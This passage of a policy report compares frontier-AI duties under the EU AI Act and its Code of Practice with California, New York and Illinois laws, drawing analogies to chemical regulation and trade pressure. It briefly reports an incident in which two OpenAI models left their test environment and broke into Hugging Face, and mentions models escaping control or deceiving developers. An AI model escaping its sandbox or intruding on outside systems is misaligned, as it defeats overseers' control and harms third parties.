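The other gap is in the data on companies. Whether an exporter would gain from an American REACH depends on how many of its products are already registered in Europe, and nobody has published those figures. The German chemical industry association confirmed to Heyen that no such dataset existed and thought one would be extremely hard to compile, because chemicals pass through so many hands and countries. The only way to find out was to ask each company, and Dow considered its figures confidential.

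A researcher could now partly test Heyen's conclusion with public records. ECHA publishes which companies have registered which substances, and manufacturers report their larger-volume chemicals to EPA every few years. Matching the two lists would give a rough measure of how much of each company's American output REACH already covers. The match would be imperfect because non-EU manufacturers can register through an "only representative", whose name often appears instead of theirs. The researcher could then compare this measure with the companies' lobbying records on the 2010 and 2013 bills. If the companies with the greatest overlap were also the least hostile to the Democratic bills, Heyen's conclusion would need revising.

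## What the EU and the United States require of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. As of December 2026, the AI Act imposes binding safety duties on them throughout the EU, while California is the only American state that does so. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All of these laws require a company to document how it handles dangerous capabilities, which is more than TSCA required of most chemical makers. They differ mainly in what officials can do when the documented approach is poor.

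### Two tiers of model in the AI Act

The AI Act sorts models partly by how much computation went into training them, counted in single arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as of July 2026, sets out four duties for anyone who sells such a model in the EU:

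- keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Developers who release a model under a free licence and publish its weights are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries "systemic risk". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

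The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it is comparably capable. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but it must supply the evidence, and the presumption stands if the Commission finds the argument weak.

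Article 55 of the act gives these developers four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, much as the Ohio solvent company could under REACH.

The EU AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market. They began on 2 August 2025, but models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the act does not cover models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before it sells them.

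### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is only a few lines long. The detail is in the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework for judging risk. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. For each, it defines in advance the level of risk it would not accept. It then tests the model, estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company has promised not to release the model.

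The company must send the AI Office a report on the model, including its reasoning, by the time it releases the model. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. It must set a security goal for the model's weights that covers threats from both outside hackers and its own staff.

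The code sets deadlines for the act's duty to report incidents "without undue delay". A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in July 2025, but the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed and are applying it. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet all its duties under the act, and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. The code's role is roughly that of REACH's data requirements for each tonnage band, except that AI companies can propose their own substitute.

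### The AI Office's powers

The Commission couldn't enforce any of this against model developers for the first year, until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit is the higher one for developers with more than €500 million in turnover, which includes most frontier developers.

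The Commission can also make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it can order safety measures only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. This requirement resembles the restriction procedure in REACH, where the authorities must justify a restriction.

The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where these fail. But the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it got the power to enforce them, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

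The AI Office probably cannot do much more. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising these models by 2030. EPA's record since 2016 shows how understaffing can limit a stronger law. The AI Office's task is easier in one respect, because no products are waiting for its approval, but it also has no deadlines that a court could enforce.

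An incident in July 2026 tested the reporting system just before the powers began. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

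### What the simplification package changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of the simplification drive that also loosened EU chemical rules. Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in May 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the AI Office's powers over models began.

The main relief went to a different group, companies covered by the AI Act's long set of rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI inside medical devices. The Commission had wanted to delay those rules until technical standards were ready. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final law instead sets fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most uses listed in the act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

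The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text, keeps the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the 10²⁵ threshold and the fines for model developers, but changes the status of the Code of Practice. Before, the Commission could approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Now it only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. The preamble states that codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption of compliance. Companies can still rely on an adequate code to show what they have done, but the Commission has lost the simplest way of making the code apply to companies that refused to sign.

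In other ways frontier developers now face more supervision. The AI Office alone will police most AI products that a company builds on its own model, such as chatbots, work that national authorities would otherwise have shared. For those products it can inspect offices in the EU and charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it defies an order. From 2 December 2026, the package also bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Overall, the package is deregulation for many of these developers' customers, but hardly for the developers themselves.

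### California's law and the two that follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the only American state law on frontier models now in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

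A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides that a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does in response, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

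When it releases a model, the company must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessment. It must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. This goes further than the AI Act, which generally doesn't cover a model the company never releases.

An official analysis for the California Legislature calls this a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, wording close to TSCA's standard.

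New York's legislature put a similar ban into its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that the legislature rewrite it, and the rewritten version, signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the ban. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, shows that the rewrite also brought the act closer to California's law. It adopted the same $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

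New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules. New York's requirements could therefore grow without another vote by the legislature. California gave no agency a general power to write rules. Hochul also announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

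Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as built on the same template as the California and New York laws, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no similar requirement in either state. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with laws that rely on companies' own documents. The auditor checks whether the company complies, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

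### No federal equivalent

The closest thing to a federal duty on frontier AI developers was an order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2023. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later used, and about their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress had not replaced it by July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Pritzker, when he signed the Illinois law, said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. The federal AI order that has drawn the most attention directs agencies to challenge state laws and places no safety duties on developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).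 General federal laws, such as those on fraud and exports, still apply to AI companies.

### The laws item by item

The European column combines the act with the Code of Practice because most large developers have signed the code. Entries that come from the code are labeled.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, with framework and audits from 2028 |
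| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Safety framework | Code: goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed to reduce risk | Published in full, apart from trade secrets and similar redactions | Published | Published |
| Testing | Required, including adversarial tests | Company describes and follows its own method | As in California | As in California |
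| Outside assessment | Code: independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required; company reports whether it used any | None required | Yearly independent audit |
| Incident reports | Code: 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Security of weights | Required for the model and its hardware | Framework must cover it | Framework must cover it | Framework must cover it |
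| Whistleblowers | EU directive on whistleblowers; AI Office reporting tool | Bans retaliation; large developers need an anonymous channel | General labour law | Internal reporting channels |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover; model can be withdrawn | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

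Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) is the source for that state's reporting deadlines.

California and the EU both require incident reports, but California's list of "critical safety incidents" is short and includes the theft of model weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Under the European code, a company must report a theft within five days even if it has hurt nobody so far. The Hugging Face break-in probably would not have qualified as a critical safety incident in California either, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

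California's whistleblower law offers stronger protection than the EU's directive to engineers in San Francisco, where many of the people who know about a dangerous model work. The directive works through the laws of EU member states, so it is unclear how much it would help those engineers. California's law was written for them, though it covers only employees whose job includes addressing safety risks.

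The EU and California also differ in who receives the information. In the EU, the detailed documents go to officials, who must keep them confidential. California makes more information public and gives officials less. Chemical regulation was nearly the reverse, because ECHA publishes much of what companies file, while EPA long accepted most trade-secret claims without checking them.

### Who has to show what

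REACH and TSCA differ on who must act first and on what happens to a product if nobody acts. Under the AI Act, the developer must act first. It has to test the model, judge the risk and write down why it thinks the risk is acceptable. If it disputes the model's classification, it has to make the case against it. REACH, which the EU adopted in 2006, also requires companies to act first.

But the AI Act has no rule as strict as REACH's "no data, no market". A developer that releases a model without a proper assessment breaks the law and risks a fine, but the model stays on sale until the AI Office acts. The difference is smaller in practice, since many chemicals stayed on sale with incomplete REACH dossiers. It still matters because the evaluation unit has only 36 people, so a model released without a proper assessment will often stay on sale.

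California's SB 53 doesn't fit either chemical model. It makes the company produce information before release, which the old TSCA did not, but it sets no safety standard that the information must meet. A company breaks the law if it fails to publish, makes false statements, hides an incident or departs from its own framework. The attorney general could have proof that a model is dangerous and still have no case under the law, as long as the company had done what it said it would. Under TSCA, by contrast, EPA could try to ban a dangerous substance such as asbestos.

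The ban on releasing a model with an "unreasonable risk", which Newsom vetoed and New York deleted, would have closed that gap. But the state's attorney general would still have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable, which EPA spent decades failing to do for chemicals. So even the strictest of these American proposals relied partly on the regulator to prove danger, though SB 1047 would also have required the developer to assess the model first.

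No jurisdiction in the table makes a frontier developer wait for an official's decision, even if its model could help someone make a pathogen. The United States does require companies to wait for one on a new industrial chemical, drug or pesticide.

### One model under both systems

An imaginary company in San Francisco has $4 billion in yearly revenue and has signed the European code. In January 2027 it starts training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days. At a steady pace, the run passes the European threshold on the third day and the American one on the thirtieth.

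The company planned a run of that size, so it knows in advance that it will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. California law requires no such notice, but it does require the company to follow the framework already published on its website.

In May, tests show that the model could help a person with little training grow a dangerous virus. The company adds filters that block most such requests and has an outside evaluator try to get past them. It decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, sends its report to the AI Office and publishes a shorter one for California and New York. On 1 June it releases the model in the EU and the United States without approval from officials in either place.

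In August a researcher finds a simple way around the filters. The AI Office can now demand the company's records and test the model itself. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the office can order better filters, and it can have the model restricted or withdrawn in the EU. If the company broke its duties, the fine could reach 3 percent of turnover, or $120 million.

California's attorney general would compare the company's conduct with its framework. If the framework promised a new assessment within 30 days of any such discovery and the company missed the deadline, the penalty for that violation would be at most $1 million, 1/120 of the European maximum. If the framework made no such promise and the company followed it, the company would face no penalty under SB 53 and could leave the filters as they are for its American customers.

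## Whether compliance costs and trade pressure work the same way for AI

American AI developers are in roughly the position Dow and DuPont were in around 2010, with detailed duties in Europe and lighter ones at home. REACH did little to make chemical exporters want a similar American law. Registration cost the big companies little, didn't affect the products they sold in the US, and applied to their main rivals too. AI models differ from chemicals in ways that could change this result, and people were making forecasts about this before the EU had finished writing the AI Act.

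### Forecasts of a Brussels Effect

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made the most detailed forecast, three months before ChatGPT appeared. They thought both forms of the Brussels Effect were likely for parts of the AI Act. Their argument about companies rests on what they call "early forking". Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and the EU requires it to keep a record of every decision. To sell Americans a version without records, the company has to split the product early in development and maintain both versions, so selling the European version everywhere may be cheaper.

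They expected this for some of the systems that the act calls high-risk, which they estimated at 5 to 15 percent of the European AI market. Medical devices and some software for managing workers were likely cases. Credit scoring was less likely, because companies already build those systems separately for each region. They also expected other governments to copy parts of the act, though they thought China more likely to do so than the United States.

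Nobody can check the forecast about high-risk systems yet, because the EU has postponed those rules until at least December 2027. The Commission's original proposal put no duties on developers of general-purpose models, which Siegmann and Anderljung called foundation models. The two remarked in passing that these developers might choose to meet EU requirements anyway, so that customers could build lawful products on their models. That remark has turned out to matter more than the forecast, because the final act put duties on the developers directly. Their doubt about the United States has held up at the federal level, where Congress has passed nothing similar.

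Alex Engler expected a smaller global effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, which examined the proposal one kind of product at a time. Companies that put AI into lifts or medical devices would probably follow the EU's rules worldwide, because running two production lines is expensive. A platform like LinkedIn probably would too, because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users. But a company that builds separate hiring models for separate countries could apply the rules only to the European ones, since software is much easier to vary than a production line. Engler also predicted that most websites would tell visitors everywhere when they were talking to a chatbot, because the notice costs almost nothing.

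The EU's labelling rules took effect only on 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations had by then signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. That shows willingness to comply in Europe, but signing doesn't commit anyone to label content for Americans. A larger gap is that Engler's analysis covers high-risk systems and chatbots but not the training of frontier models, which is the part of the AI business that most resembles a conveyor belt.

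Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, summarises a different worry, raised by Almada and Radu (2024), that the act might well become a global standard and that this could do harm. The act aims to protect fundamental rights but borrows its method from product safety law, which is designed for physical dangers, and countries that copied the act would copy that weakness. The American laws on frontier models haven't tested this worry, because they deal with mass casualties, cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave fundamental rights to other statutes.

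Crum doubts that the EU will set the standard alone. Crum expects governments facing such an uncertain technology to watch one another and borrow selectively, with the EU sometimes borrowing from others. Crum also reports that China's interest in cooperating on rules seems to have fallen since the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. This counts against the more confident forecasts about China. Crum wrote in August 2025, the month the duties on general-purpose models began, so all the evidence on how companies behave is more recent.

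### Who signed the code

About 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, were among the first to sign the EU's Code of Practice (Kroet, 2025). *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which the Commission updates as it confirms signatures, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. It lists xAI separately because xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek isn't on the list.

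Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Meta has been more willing to make voluntary commitments in the US. In September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a four-point safety commitment at the White House, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

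Neither refusal looks like a protest against the cost of safety testing. xAI accepted the chapter with the most demanding tests and rejected the two on transparency and copyright. Those two chapters concern a company's training data, which can expose it to lawsuits.

The companies that signed the code mostly say how little it changes. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI describes signing as reinforcing measures it had already pioneered, including a 2023 safety policy. Anthropic said it signed because the code advances principles it had long supported. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and the Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden than if they proved compliance another way.

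All this is partly public relations, as was Dow's praise for REACH. But when chemical companies expected REACH to be expensive, they campaigned against it, and the ACC circulated cost estimates in the billions of dollars. Frontier developers have run no comparable campaign over the cost of the code's safety chapter.

### One document for several laws

According to OpenAI, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary that the European code calls for. Anthropic also uses one compliance framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the European code, and then on SB 53 and companies' existing policies.

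So American readers get much the same documents as Europeans, but this is weak evidence of a de facto Brussels Effect. A document on a company's website is available to everyone unless the company takes steps to hide it. The companies also had such policies before they were required to. OpenAI's dates from 2023, and in May 2024 it joined other developers in safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, months before the experts began drafting the code. OpenAI and Anthropic say their policies go beyond what the laws require. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the process a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", which fits the dates better than a rule spreading outwards from Brussels.

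OpenAI itself gives the EU somewhat more credit in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which describes how the company strengthened its approach to safety and security in line with the European framework. It came out on 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained the power to fine developers, when OpenAI had good reason to sound cooperative. To measure the EU's influence, someone would have to compare the company's tests before and after the code and identify any it added because of the code.

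The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the standard example of the Brussels Effect in technology. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked the privacy policies of companies that offer language models and found that they still use the GDPR's terms worldwide. The AI Act had left "only faint traces", and Mistral was the only company to refer to it explicitly. Privacy policies are a weak test of the AI Act's influence, since it is mainly about other things, but they do show that the GDPR has spread much further.

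Compliance has been patchy with a more awkward EU duty, which requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. SB 53 has no such requirement. In August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing (AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Companies are supposed to list the websites they crawled, but none had named any. Developers seem happy to publish worldwide what they were already willing to publish, but slow to publish the rest even in Europe.

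### Models that arrived late

A company can also respond to a European rule by keeping its product out of Europe. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that Google, Apple and Meta had held back new AI products from Europe, and that many European policymakers suspected them of doing so to make a political point. Google, for example, launched AI summaries above its search results in the United States in May 2024 and in Europe later.

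The best data come from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11 percent of the releases reached the EU late or never, and 7 percent reached the UK late or never. Meta had the highest share in the EU, at about 26 percent. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases in the two places mainly to regulation.

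The regulation behind the delays was mostly data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the act's duties on models had applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the AI Office could not yet enforce them. The way officials applied the rules also mattered, since the UK has nearly the same data protection law as the EU and saw fewer delays. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal blames the EU's slow and contradictory interpretations and notes that the British regulator quickly settled whether Meta could train its model.

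A delay is the opposite of a Brussels Effect, because the company postpones the sale instead of changing its product. Bradford's condition that companies cannot easily escape the regulator was mostly met for chemicals, because a factory in Germany needed its solvent. An AI developer loses little by making Europeans wait a few months. But companies seem to find delays less attractive than they used to. Between January and May 2026, none of the four withheld or delayed a publicly released model in Europe.

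GovAI also found that Europeans waited 71 days for the chat application of Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable model on the market, while developers in Europe could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as Americans.

### Whether a model can be split

Separating a frontier model from its European compliance is harder than separating a solvent from its REACH dossier, but only in some respects. A European duty's effect outside Europe depends on whether it applies to how the model is made or to the service people use.

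| Duty or measure | What it applies to | Can the company confine it to Europe? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy | Data gathered before training | Only by training a second model |
| Safety tests | The model, before release and after major changes | Hardly, since the findings are about the same model that Americans use |
| Protecting the weights | Every place that holds a copy | Hardly, since a thief needs only one copy |
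| Published framework and reports | A website | Yes in law, but readers everywhere can see them |
| Filters on dangerous requests | The service, user by user | Yes |
| Voice, image and video features | The service | Yes |
| Incident reports and answers to officials | European authorities | Yes |

Copyright policy is the clearest case in which separate EU and US versions of a model would have to diverge early in development. EU law lets publishers refuse to have their work copied for training. A developer that honours a refusal leaves the work out of its training data, so the model lacks it in the US as well as the EU. If a training run costs $300 million, a second model that ignored the refusals and served only Americans would cost about as much again, so the company will probably train one model and apply either the European policy or no policy. This may help explain why xAI refused the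 copyright chapter.

Safety tests are more like a REACH dossier, because a developer runs them once and the result doesn't oblige it to change anything for Americans. If the San Francisco company finds that its model could help someone grow a virus, it can switch on its filters for European users and leave them off at home. But the company would know that its American product is dangerous and have a document proving it that a plaintiff's lawyer could request. REACH tests left chemical companies with a similar problem. The pressure to act on such findings would come from American courts and customers, without any new American law.

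Filters are easier to vary by country than a chemical company's products, because the developer can change them for each user without changing the model. Companies still have reasons to use the same filters everywhere, since a second set needs its own testing and Europeans could reach the American service through a VPN. But these are reasons of convenience, and a company that thought its filters were driving away American customers could use different ones in the US.

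The act generally exempts models that stay in the laboratory, but Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may still cover some models a company never releases publicly. If the AI Office adopts that reading, more of the duties will apply while a company is developing a model, when it can't separate them by market. This would matter more if developers kept their strongest systems for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026.

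A frontier model is harder to divide by market than a chemical dossier, so the EU's rules on training and security will reach Americans more reliably than REACH registration did. But Americans will then benefit without Congress acting, and a developer that already follows a rule everywhere needs another reason to ask Congress to make it law. In Vogel's account, that reason is competition from rivals that haven't paid to comply.

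### A fixed cost for two developers

Most measures in the European code cost about the same whether a model earns a lot or a little. Public figures are scarce, so the amounts here are invented. Suppose a developer employs 40 people on testing, security and reports at $300,000 each a year, pays outside evaluators $6 million, and spends $2 million on lawyers and paperwork. The total is $20 million a year.

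- The San Francisco company has $4 billion in yearly revenue, so it spends 0.5 percent of it.
- A smaller developer has $100 million in revenue and one model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. It spends 20 percent.

The large company's cost, 0.5 percent of turnover, is ten times the share that the Commission expected REACH to cost the chemical industry. That is still small for a company that spends far more on computing. The small company's cost might determine whether it sells in Europe at all.

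If Congress passed the European duties as American law and the small developer sold only to Americans, it would pay the full $20 million. The large company already has the tests and reports, so it would pay perhaps another $1 million for lawyers. Its advantage would be $19 million a year, much as a REACH-style law would have given the Ohio company an advantage over its Indiana rival.

This is a poor reason for the large developer to lobby, because the small one has a fortieth of its revenue and isn't an important competitor. The important competitors are Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, which all sell in Europe and owe the same duties there. Heyen found that large chemical exporters were in the same position, but the overlap is greater in AI. The Ohio company exported two of its ten chemicals, while a frontier developer sells much the same few models in the US and Europe.

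Anthropic's stated preferences support the same conclusion. It endorsed California's SB 53 and praised the law for exempting smaller companies from unnecessary burdens, but a company trying to raise its small rivals' costs would have wanted that exemption removed. The law's $500 million revenue threshold spares the small developer in this example most of the duties, and the developer's model is too small for the law to cover anyway.

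The example doesn't rule out one version of the cost mechanism. Anthropic had a voluntary safety policy before either law existed, and says it has long advocated a federal framework. A developer that chooses to spend heavily on safety has a reason to want large competitors that spend less to do the same. The California effect follows the same logic, except that here the company imposed the cost on itself, so it would have this reason even if the AI Act did not exist.

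A different group of companies, those that buy models from frontier developers and build on them, complains more loudly about cost. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) describes a trade group's survey in which nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies said regulation had delayed their products, compared with 44 percent of small American ones. The survey covered regulation in general, and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply. The Korean news article *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimate that those rules will cost about €29,300 a year for each system, so a hospital software company with ten such systems would pay about €293,000 a year. Many of these companies are European, so they complain to Brussels and to their own governments.

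### Tariffs and trade investigations

Like REACH, the AI Act doesn't make access to the EU market depend on the law in a developer's home country. A San Francisco company can sell in Belgium whether or not Congress ever regulates it. American developers therefore lose nothing in Europe by not having a federal law, and have no trade reason to want one.

The trade pressure has instead come from Washington, mostly over other European laws. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which every EU member state supported. Bertuzzi reported that on 1 August, when the Commission confirmed the Code of Practice as a way to comply with the act, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code.

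Three weeks later the EU and the United States published a joint statement on their tariff deal. They pledged to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not charge network usage fees, which European telecoms companies wanted large websites to pay. The statement did not mention the AI Act.

US trade threats over European digital policy grew in 2026. In June President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine over France's tax on digital services, and Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports the same threat against any EU country planning such a tax. In July American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation into two EU laws on large online platforms, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Their request did not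 name the AI Act either.

On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government impose tariffs on countries whose policies it finds unfair to American business. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* quotes him accusing the EU of "robbing" American companies. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (冯, 2026) reports a complaint by Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, that the EU's fines on Google came to more than 2 percent of the EU budget. It also quotes Yan Guangpu, a trade consultant, who says such tariffs would mostly hit European exporters with no connection to technology.

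A tariff works differently from the campaign against REACH, in which American officials used cables and visits to try to persuade European ministers that the law would hurt Europe's economy. A tariff on wine hurts that economy directly and gives winemakers a reason to lobby against rules on search engines.

### Who wanted the delay

The EU loosened the AI Act during this period. It delayed the rules on high-risk systems by 12 months for AI built into regulated products and 16 months for most other systems, and gave up its power to make the Code of Practice binding on companies that had not signed. Crum mentions American pressure as one reason the Commission considered a pause, along with similar signals from European companies and politicians. The question is how much each contributed.

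The pattern of relief suggests that American pressure was not the main cause. The administration's complaint about the act in August 2025 concerned the code, so relief in response to it should have gone mainly to American frontier developers. But their duties began the day after the complaint, and the AI Office got its powers over them on schedule a year later. The big delay was to the rules on high-risk systems, which burden European makers of medical devices and machinery as well as American software companies.

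In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had published an open letter calling for a two-year pause. The delay was also part of a wider drive that relaxed rules on chemical labels and fertiliser ingredients, which American technology companies had no interest in. Academics as well as lobbyists thought the act unwieldy. University of Exeter's *EU's AI "guardrails" cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* summarises a study in which academics call the act too heavy to keep up with the technology and the recent changes a "partial retreat".

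The dates rule out some American influence but not all of it. European negotiators reached agreement on 7 May 2026, according to AI Central, after a six-month rush to change the rules on high-risk systems before they applied. The Section 301 threat came in July, too late to have affected that text. The threats and complaints of 2025 could have influenced it, because they came before the Commission proposed the delay that November. The change to the code's status is the most likely American success, because it protects companies that refused to sign, the largest of which is Meta. But European negotiators may have had their own reasons for it.

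American pressure hasn't stopped the EU from applying its laws to American companies. The Commission fined Google two days after Stanciuc reported the lawmakers' request. A month after Trump announced the investigation, the AI Office sent developers its first requests for information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed afterwards. Pressure may still have led officials not to open some investigations, since such decisions leave no public record.

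On balance, the evidence suggests that Europe's own worries about competitiveness were the main cause of the delay, and that American pressure made it easier. The causes of the 2003 concessions on REACH are similarly hard to separate, because the Americans were asking for much of what European industry wanted.

The United States can also restrict European access to AI in a way it never could with chemicals, because most leading AI developers are American. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos models offline worldwide, three days after Fable's public release (CEPS, *Why we have six months to regulate the AI*, 2026). GovAI suggests that American national security decisions may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

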